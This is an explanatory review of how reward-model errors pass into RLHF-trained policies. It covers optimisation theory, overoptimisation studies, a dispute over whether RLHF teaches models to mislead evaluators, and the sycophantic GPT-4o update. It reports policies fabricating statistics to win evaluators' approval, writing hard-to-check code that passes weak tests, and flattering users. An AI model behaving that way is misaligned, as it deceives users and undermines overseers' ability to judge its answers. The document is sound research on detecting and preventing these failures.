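*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a reward model's error into two parts. One part comes from having too few examples or too small a model, and it shrinks with more examples or a larger model. The other comes from patterns in the data, such as labellers' tendency to choose longer answers, and collecting more pairs in the same way does not remove it. A few examples of a spoon behind the head might have corrected the feeding robot, but another 50,000 of a spoon approaching from the front would not have.

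Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to an early version of their training set, and the resulting reward model did no better than the one trained on the small starting set alone. When they added curated pairs instead, scores rose steadily. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

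This experiment doesn't separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of shortcuts, because curation changes both the labels and the mix of pairs. There is some evidence that bad labels mattered. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the discarded pairs and adding them back raised scores further at every stage, which would be unlikely if most of the original labels had been right.

### Reward models trained on facts

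The labels are not the only problem, because a reward model trained on true and false statements can still learn something besides truth. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on such statements and found that they also acquired a political lean.

Researchers trained reward models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each of four data sets: claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. In 11 of the 12 combinations of data set and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the difference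 usually grew with model size. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

Political content in the training data is unlikely to explain the reward models' political lean. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of one data set and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. Wording could also be responsible. For example, if both false statements and right-leaning ones contained "not" more often, a reward model might penalise the word. To test this, they trained a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, but not on the other three data sets. Style could still matter in ways that such a simple model can't detect.

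It is still unknown why the reward models score left-leaning statements higher. On climate change, left-leaning statements may agree with the science more often, which would partly justify their higher scores. But most of the political statements express values and are neither true nor false. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all the political statements and may have phrased one side better. Fulay and colleagues say that their reward models may have learned quirks of the data sets instead of truth.

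The study is relevant here because correct labels restrict what a reward model learns only on the kind of text they cover. On other text, the scores can depend on features that nobody meant to teach. The study doesn't measure how often these reward models score a false statement above a true one.

### Facts that the reward model does not know

A scalar reward model cannot look anything up, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. It can learn the capital of Australia from a corrected label, but that label won't help it score answers about the capital of Kazakhstan if it hasn't learned that fact too.

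When a reward model can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, surface features are the best evidence available. Suppose the longer answer was correct in 55% of the training pairs. The best-fitting score then gives the longer answer a bonus of log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20, so whenever the longer answer is wrong, the correct answer scores 0.20 lower. This error remains even if every label is right, because the score is already the best prediction the model can make from the features it detects.

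How much of the failure rate comes from missing facts is hard to measure. One clue, as in the experiment by Malik and colleagues, is that larger models do better on factuality when the training data stay the same. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report these RewardBench 2 scores for the Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2:

| Parameters | Factuality | Mathematics | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 58.2% | 71.6% | 79.4% |
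| 1.7 billion | 65.8% | 72.7% | 88.5% |
| 4 billion | 77.3% | 73.2% | 96.6% |
| 8 billion | 79.8% | 77.0% | 96.4% |

Larger models score almost 22 points higher on factuality and about 5 points higher on mathematics, as one would expect if smaller models were limited by the facts they had stored. They also score 17 points higher on staying on topic, which requires little factual knowledge, so they may just be better at reading and comparing answers. A cleaner test would be to ask the underlying language model each question directly, then count how many of the reward model's errors concern facts that the language model also gets wrong.

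Missing knowledge isn't the whole explanation. In the sycophancy tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models changed their ranking on questions they had just got right, when the user suggested a wrong answer.

### What more data and better labels can fix

| Cause | More data of the same kind | Better labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling mistakes | Removes the effect | Removes the effect |
| Mistakes that most labellers share | No help | Removes the effect |
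| Shortcuts that agree with correct labels | Little help | No help |
| Facts the reward model lacks | Helps only with facts in the new data | No help beyond the labelled facts |

To break a shortcut, developers need pairs in which the wrong answer has the surface feature that the reward model favours. If the model favours length, for example, a short correct answer can be paired with a long wrong one. This helps only if the labeller notices the error. Otherwise the pair strengthens the shortcut, so these pairs need more careful labelling than ordinary ones.

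A reward model that lacks the facts to judge an answer needs either a base model with more factual knowledge or evidence supplied with the answer. Preference data can also add some knowledge. Liu, Zeng and colleagues think the amount of information in their 26 million preference pairs is a likely reason for their reward models' higher factuality scores.

Skywork's new data cut the failure rate on RM-Bench's style-matched pairs by four fifths without a larger model, so the training data probably caused most of the 2024 failures on that test.

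## Can a better policy optimiser make up for a wrong reward?

A developer may have to use a reward model that scores some wrong answers above correct ones because nobody has better preference data. Replacing PPO with another procedure, such as DPO or best-of-N, affects how far the policy moves, which answers it tries and when it stops. But these procedures have no information about correctness beyond the rewards or the preference labels, so none can be used to identify which of those are wrong.

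### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tries to maximise the following quantity for each prompt x:

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and the KL term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. The best possible policy has a simple form. Multiply the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(r(x, y) / β), then divide by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one:

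π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

To see why no policy beats π\*, solve this equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into J and simplifying leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL term is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum.

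Now compare one correct and one wrong answer to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels, and the log-odds of the correct answer against the wrong one change by the reward margin divided by β:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + margin / β.

The correct answer about Schrödinger's cat scores 0.18 below the long wrong one. If the reference policy gives only these two answers and is correct 60% of the time, its odds of being correct are 1.5. With β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by exp(−1.8) ≈ 0.165, which reduces them to about 0.25. The trained policy is therefore correct about 20% of the time.

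A stronger penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward. The optimal policy is correct 56% of the time with β = 1, compared with 4% with β = 0.05. But a stronger penalty also limits the policy's gains where the reward model is right. With a margin of +0.18, the optimal policy is correct 90% of the time at β = 0.1 and 64% at β = 1.

A better optimiser cannot help here because, by the last expression for J, a policy falls short of the maximum by β × KL(π ‖ π\*). An optimiser that achieves a higher J therefore brings the policy closer, in KL divergence, to π\*, which is 20% correct. If training stalls while the policy is still 50% correct, users get better answers than if the optimiser had reached π\*.

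### Best-of-N ignores the size of the margin

Best-of-N has no KL coefficient β and uses only the order of the scores. If every wrong answer scores above every correct one, best-of-N returns a correct answer only when all N draws are correct. For a policy that is correct 60% of the time, that probability is 0.6^N.

| N | Correct if wrong answers always score higher | Correct if correct answers always score higher |
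|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 84% |
| 4 | 13% | 97% |
| 8 | 2% | 99.9% |

These figures are the same whether the margin is −0.01 or −5. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, a margin of −0.01 would lower accuracy only from 60% to 58%, while −5 would remove the correct answer almost entirely. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer a KL penalty if they expect many tiny errors in the rewards, and best-of-N with a small N if they expect a few enormous ones. Both methods still make the policy less accurate on prompts with a negative margin.

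### DPO and the same preferences

DPO skips the reward model, so one might hope that it also avoids the reward model's mistakes. But its loss comes from the optimum just derived. The equation that expresses the reward in terms of π\* holds for any reward, so the language model under training can take the place of π\*. This gives the implicit score that Leng and colleagues used, plus a term that depends only on the prompt:

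implicit reward = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The extra term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, and DPO puts the remaining difference into the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))).

DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning produce the same policy if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, there are enough of them to determine the preference between any two answers, the reward model and the policy can both represent whatever the data imply, and training reaches the true minimum. The choices of the labeller who misses most errors imply a margin of about −0.24 when the wrong answer is longer. With β = 0.1, either method then takes a policy that starts at 60% correct down to about 12%.

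Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the two methods can learn different things from the same labels. For RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues compared DPO models with ordinary scalar reward models trained on the same four data sets. They ranked each pair of answers by the DPO model's implicit reward, with the chat model Tulu-2-13B as the reference, and also by the answers' probability under the DPO model alone. The table gives average accuracy over the whole benchmark, where guessing scores 50%.

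| Preference data | Scalar reward model | DPO with reference | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The DPO models do better on all four data sets, by 2 to 5 points, but even the best of them ranks 38% of the pairs wrongly. Liu, Yao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the reference model, because accuracy drops by 6 to 14 points without it. The drop is weak support for their explanation. A text's probability depends heavily on its length and on how ordinary its wording is, and dividing by the reference probability removes much of that effect. The drop therefore shows that the implicit reward needs both parts of its formula, but not why the complete formula beats a scalar reward model.

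### Some wrong margins are compatible with rising accuracy

A faulty reward model can still make the policy more accurate on average. So far each prompt has had only one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, with the wrong one scoring higher. On other prompts the correct answer may score higher, which makes the margin positive. Suppose the policy starts at 60% correct on every prompt, the margin is +0.18 on 85% of prompts and −0.18 on the other 15%, and β = 0.1. Accuracy then rises to 90% on the first group and falls to 20% on the second, so the average rises from 60% to about 80%.

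There is a general condition for this. Let A be the probability that the policy π\* answers a given prompt correctly. As 1/β increases, the probability of each answer y changes at the rate

π\*(y | x) × (r(x, y) − average reward under π\*).

Adding this up over the correct answers gives the rate at which accuracy changes with 1/β. The sum is the covariance of reward and correctness under π\*, where correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can also be written as

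A × (1 − A) × (average reward of correct answers − average reward of wrong answers).

Accuracy on a prompt therefore rises as long as correct answers score higher than wrong ones on average, even if some wrong answers score higher than every correct one. We average the covariances over many prompts to find whether average accuracy rises.

But the averages depend on the current policy, and the policy changes. Suppose that the reference policy gives three answers to a question:

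- the correct answer, with probability 50% and reward 1;
- a common wrong answer, with probability 45% and reward 0;
- a rare wrong answer, with probability 5% and reward 1.5.

At the start, the wrong answers have an average reward of only 0.15, so optimisation helps.

| β | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.58 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 45% |
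| 0.1 | 1.47 | 6% |

As β falls, the common wrong answer disappears first, and accuracy rises. The remaining wrong answers are then mostly of the rare kind, which scores higher than the correct answer. The covariance between reward and correctness turns negative at β ≈ 0.52. Below that value, accuracy falls while the average reward keeps rising, so a developer who tracked only the reward would miss the decline.

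The accuracy of best-of-N has a similar peak in this example. Best-of-N returns the correct answer when the draws include at least one correct answer and no rare wrong one. The probability of this is 0.95^N − 0.45^N, so accuracy reaches 77% at N = 4, falls to 44% at N = 16 and is below 4% at N = 64. When N is small, the draws seldom include the rare wrong answer, so the mistake in its score seldom matters. The choice of optimiser and stopping point can therefore change accuracy a lot, but finding the peak requires a measure of correctness other than the reward.

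Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Epistemic Traps* that failures such as sycophancy are "structural necessities". Their theory describes an agent that learns from the feedback on its own answers and cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. A policy trained on a fixed reward model is a different case. Whether it becomes more or less accurate depends on the sign of the covariance, which need not be negative.

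### Overoptimisation in experiments

In the lower rows of the table, the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used InstructGPT's reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

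The gold score first rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. With constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d).

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d grows very slowly with N. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still fitted when they tested it up to N = 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than if they had only fitted it to data they already had.

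Larger proxy reward models and more preference data generally gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-N did before producing similar gains or later losses. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold-score curves looked more alike, though PPO's peaked higher.

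Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

The gold score in this experiment is the output of another reward model, not a measure of correctness. If the gold model scores long wrong answers above short correct ones, a policy that learns to write the wrong ones will appear to improve. The experiment therefore measures the harm from differences between the proxy and the gold model, but not any harm from faults they share.

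DPO and related methods, which train directly on preference pairs, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines them using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, though a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but overoptimisation persisted and may have worsened.

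### Limits set by the preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, no policy can improve on the reference by more than

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here s is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The bound applies to any possible method of turning the comparisons into a policy.

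Suppose p is 1% and M is 300,000. The data then set a ceiling of about 4.2 standard deviations, and a KL divergence above 8.7 cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 4.7.

The proof assumes that true quality follows a normal distribution and is independent from one answer to the next, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, which is why people train them. The bound's shape is probably more useful than its exact value.

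To test how the gold score grows with M, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold model with 70 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that each reward model could achieve on 128 new prompts. A formula based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels matched the gold scores exactly, and it also fitted well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this formula.

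The results were similar for best-of-N and for the KL-penalised optimum, which the researchers simulated by reweighting 8,192 answers per prompt by exp(reward/β). They did not train a policy. Because the noise was random, the experiment leaves out mistakes that most labellers share.

### Why random error is not enough to explain the decline

Ordinary random error wouldn't cause the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues consider a reward that equals true quality plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed. Selecting for high reward then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two have equal variance, true quality rises by half as much as the reward. More noise makes this gain smaller but never makes quality fall.

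Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose one answer in a million is worthless but receives a reward of a million. A policy that gives this answer one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 1,000, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. The KL penalty therefore does little to stop the policy from reaching a very high reward, even though its answers are no better than before.

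Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the reward has heavy tails under the reference policy, and that their KL divergence from it can be arbitrarily small. They do not prove that training will find these policies. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed but unbounded, then the optimum's true quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. This second result doesn't directly cover factual questions, because correctness has an upper limit.

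Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for random text and for a chat model's answers looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards from the larger model. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained only 0.02 to 0.03 points in average reward. A stronger search might find worse cases, but these results are decent evidence that heavy tails are not the usual problem.

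The remaining assumption is independence, and Kwa and colleagues think its failure explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. In their example, the reward is right on average at every level of quality, but noisy for mediocre answers and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest rewards then go mostly to mediocre answers with lucky scores, so strong selection on the reward doesn't improve quality. The errors of real reward models also depend on the answer, as with the bonuses for length and agreement.

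### Low error on the test set, poor policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on a held-out set of answers, but optimisation changes which answers the policy gives. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study cases where a reward model has a low error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret, the shortfall in true reward from the best achievable policy.

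A small calculation shows how this can happen under a KL penalty. Suppose that the reference policy gives a certain wrong answer once in 10,000 times, and that the reward model scores this answer 5 points above all the others but scores the others perfectly. The average squared error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.0025. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the wrong answer's odds by exp(10) ≈ 22,000, so it gives that answer about 69% of the time. The rate would stay below 1% only if the reference policy gave the answer less than once in two million times, and no ordinary test set would contain an answer that rare.

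Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret, and similar problems persist with the kind of regularisation used in RLHF. These results concern what is possible, so we can't infer from them how often a reward model with a good test score leads to a bad policy. The simulated feeding robot in the study by Tien and colleagues is a concrete case of this happening.

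### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can produce poor results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. If all the answers a policy is likely to give have nearly the same reward, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

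The variance of the reward over the policy's own answers limits how fast training can improve the policy. The time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can also provably be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, which no real language model has.

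Razin and colleagues took the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five proxies on its labels. The proxies correctly ranked 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The researchers also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They then used each reward to train a policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a simpler algorithm related to PPO.

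The compressed reward was 100% accurate, but it improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the proxies lost this advantage because the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could start to fall. A less accurate reward model can therefore be better for a short run but worse for a long one.

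The best reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several language models, no single reward model was best for all of them. The one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. For best-of-N, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, since only the order of the scores matters.

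Razin and colleagues point out that a method called natural policy gradient can, in theory, overcome the problem of nearly flat rewards. It is impractical for language models because it involves inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Even if it were practical, it would make the policy respond more strongly to small differences in reward, whether they favoured the correct answer or the wrong one.

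## What happens to the accuracy of models trained on these rewards?

In theory, a policy becomes more accurate if correct answers score higher than wrong ones on average, and less accurate if they score lower. Testing this takes a trained policy, an answer key and, ideally, people who judge the policy's answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with all three, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They found that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing but hardly made it more accurate. Other researchers later found serious faults in the set-up, and the result reversed when they corrected those faults in one of its three settings.

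### More convincing, but no more accurate

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers, and has to pick one answer and argue for it. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the problem's tests (34 on average).

The researchers used PPO to train two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading comprehension and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. For reading comprehension, they tried one reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages, and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest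 tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged answers a model gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per answer and could run the code.

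| Task and reward | Change in answers accepted (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same questions. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

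Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain this. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

In one example, the model was asked about moving funds to open-access journals and wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. Before training, it supported this with a loose argument about costs. After training, it supplied long quotations with figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

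The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed all of the students' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

### Faults in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran part of the reading experiment with the original code. They found that the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o rated the remaining text as insufficient to settle the question in about 86–88% of examples. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without any of the passage.

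Accuracy had almost no room to rise, because a policy that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would be right only about 56–57% of the time. The original policy's accuracy fell from about 52% before training to 50% after it, the same as guessing. In the rerun, the trained policy chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers. Without the passage, a reward model can score little more than how convincing an argument sounds.

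Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to fit the longer text. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

The missing text explains only part of the reversal. When Chandna and colleagues again shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore seems to produce most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the new prompts removed the slight decline. The researchers did not test the model and the prompts separately.

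Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected policy's remaining wrong answers are. They did not test two of the three settings either. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the passage, so the same objection applies. In programming, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. These limits are less severe, and in the first version of their re-examination, posted in December 2025, Chandna and colleagues doubted that they explained most of the effect in programming.

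In a reply included in that version, Wen and colleagues write that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long text. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs. The first point is a fair defence of the reward model's design, since many real evaluators judge documents they have not read. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the text from the policy, which then cannot answer correctly even if correct answers receive higher rewards.

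The human results are still a valid measurement of what those policies did, but they apply best to tasks where neither the policy nor the reward model can find the answer, a much narrower case than ordinary RLHF. The programming result is less affected by the criticism, but its reward was based on two easy tests and no learned preferences, so it is better evidence about weak checks than about reward models.

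The corrected experiment also supports the theory. The general reward model was trained on ordinary users' preferences, which are probably biased. Training on its rewards still raised accuracy by 23 points once its input included the text needed to judge the answers.

### Do better benchmark scores mean better policies?

If errors in the reward reach the policy, reward models that make fewer errors should produce better policies. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested this with four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference data set, and four policies trained on them with PPO. The reward models' scores on the RM-Bench benchmark had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the policies' results in mathematics, programming and safety, compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for scores on the older RewardBench.

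Those p-values are consistent with a sample of 12 data points, presumably one per policy in each of the three areas. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The two intervals overlap so much that the experiment can't establish which benchmark predicts better. Both intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the three results from each policy were independent.

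The same four policies give more direct evidence that a policy can pick up its reward model's bias. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that correcting a chat test for length and formatting lowered ratings less for policies whose reward models did well on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four policies.

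Malik and colleagues had much more data for RewardBench 2. In their best-of-N experiment, the language model Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each question in seven tests, and 113 reward models each picked one answer per question. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of its picks. Of the benchmark's parts, factuality correlated most strongly with that accuracy.

The same Tulu model was trained using PPO with each of 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of various skills, and a version trained with DPO on similar data averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies at about the level of the DPO version, so a higher benchmark score within that range made little difference to the policy.

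Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse, and many of these barely improved the policy or did not improve it at all. The researchers had built them from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy was Tulu 3, a different fine-tune of the same Llama base model. Results also dropped for reward models trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty, but the gap remained.

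One possible explanation is that a reward model scores unfamiliar answers inaccurately. However, benchmark scores predicted the best-of-N results well, even though those answers came from the same starting policy. The mismatch must therefore matter mainly after PPO changes the policy's answers, or because PPO uses the sizes of the scores rather than only their order, as best-of-N does. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

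Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs. This is a reasonable way to compare what reward models can achieve, but it hides any later decline from overoptimisation.

They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Does a more consistent reward model help?

A reward model can also give a high score to an answer to a different question. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests this with pairs of similar prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Each answer is correct for one prompt and wrong for the other, so a reward model can't choose the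 right answer just by recognising good writing or a plausible fact.

Reward models built on LLaMA-7B picked the right answer for a given prompt 53.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The researchers scored 82.8% on a sample of 100. Some of the pairs involve translations, summaries or paraphrases, but the reward models did no better on technical questions, where they scored 50.1%.

Shen and colleagues then made the reward model more consistent with two techniques that need little compute. One replaced some words in the training answers with synonyms, and the other averaged an answer's score with those of similar training examples. Together they raised the score from 53.6% to 57.3%. A policy trained with the more consistent reward model gave more useful answers, but its factuality hardly changed.

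The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that inconsistent rewards make a chatbot more likely to give "inaccurate or less useful responses". The experiment supports the claim about usefulness. It is weak evidence against an effect on accuracy, because the improved reward model still scored the wrong answer higher in 43% of pairs. A gain of under four points may be too small to affect how often the policy is factually correct.

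### The most accurate reward model may not give the best policy

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied factuality directly in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They saved reward models at many stages of training, with accuracy at spotting factual errors ranging from 64% to 77%. They then used each reward model to train small T5 language models with PPO to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The most factual language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy, and the pattern was similar for relevance and completeness.

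Chen and colleagues scored those policies' answers with a separate reward model, without human checks, and that model was only 77.8% accurate at judging factuality. A policy could therefore score well by making errors that this model fails to detect. Chance may also have affected the result. When researchers test many reward models of varying accuracy, the best result will usually come from one between the least and most accurate, even if accuracy makes no difference.

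Training with the most accurate reward models may also have been slow because they gave nearly equal scores, a problem Razin and colleagues identified. Chen and colleagues' data do not clearly fit this explanation. They report that the best reward model for factuality gave rewards that varied less than those of the most accurate one, but elsewhere they attribute its success to rewards that varied more.

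These small experiments are not a reason to prefer a less accurate reward model when the goal is correct answers. Malik and colleagues' best-of-N results suggest that more accurate reward models work better, and those results are based on far more reward models and on tests with known answers.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two explanations.

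The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared the next day and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. These cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

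OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for user ratings, the candid reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts it 0.2 points lower, even though the scores from each signal are the same. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

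OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Its standard evaluations, which include mathematics, programming and chat, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

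The trial was unlikely to reveal this fault because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. If people give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial.

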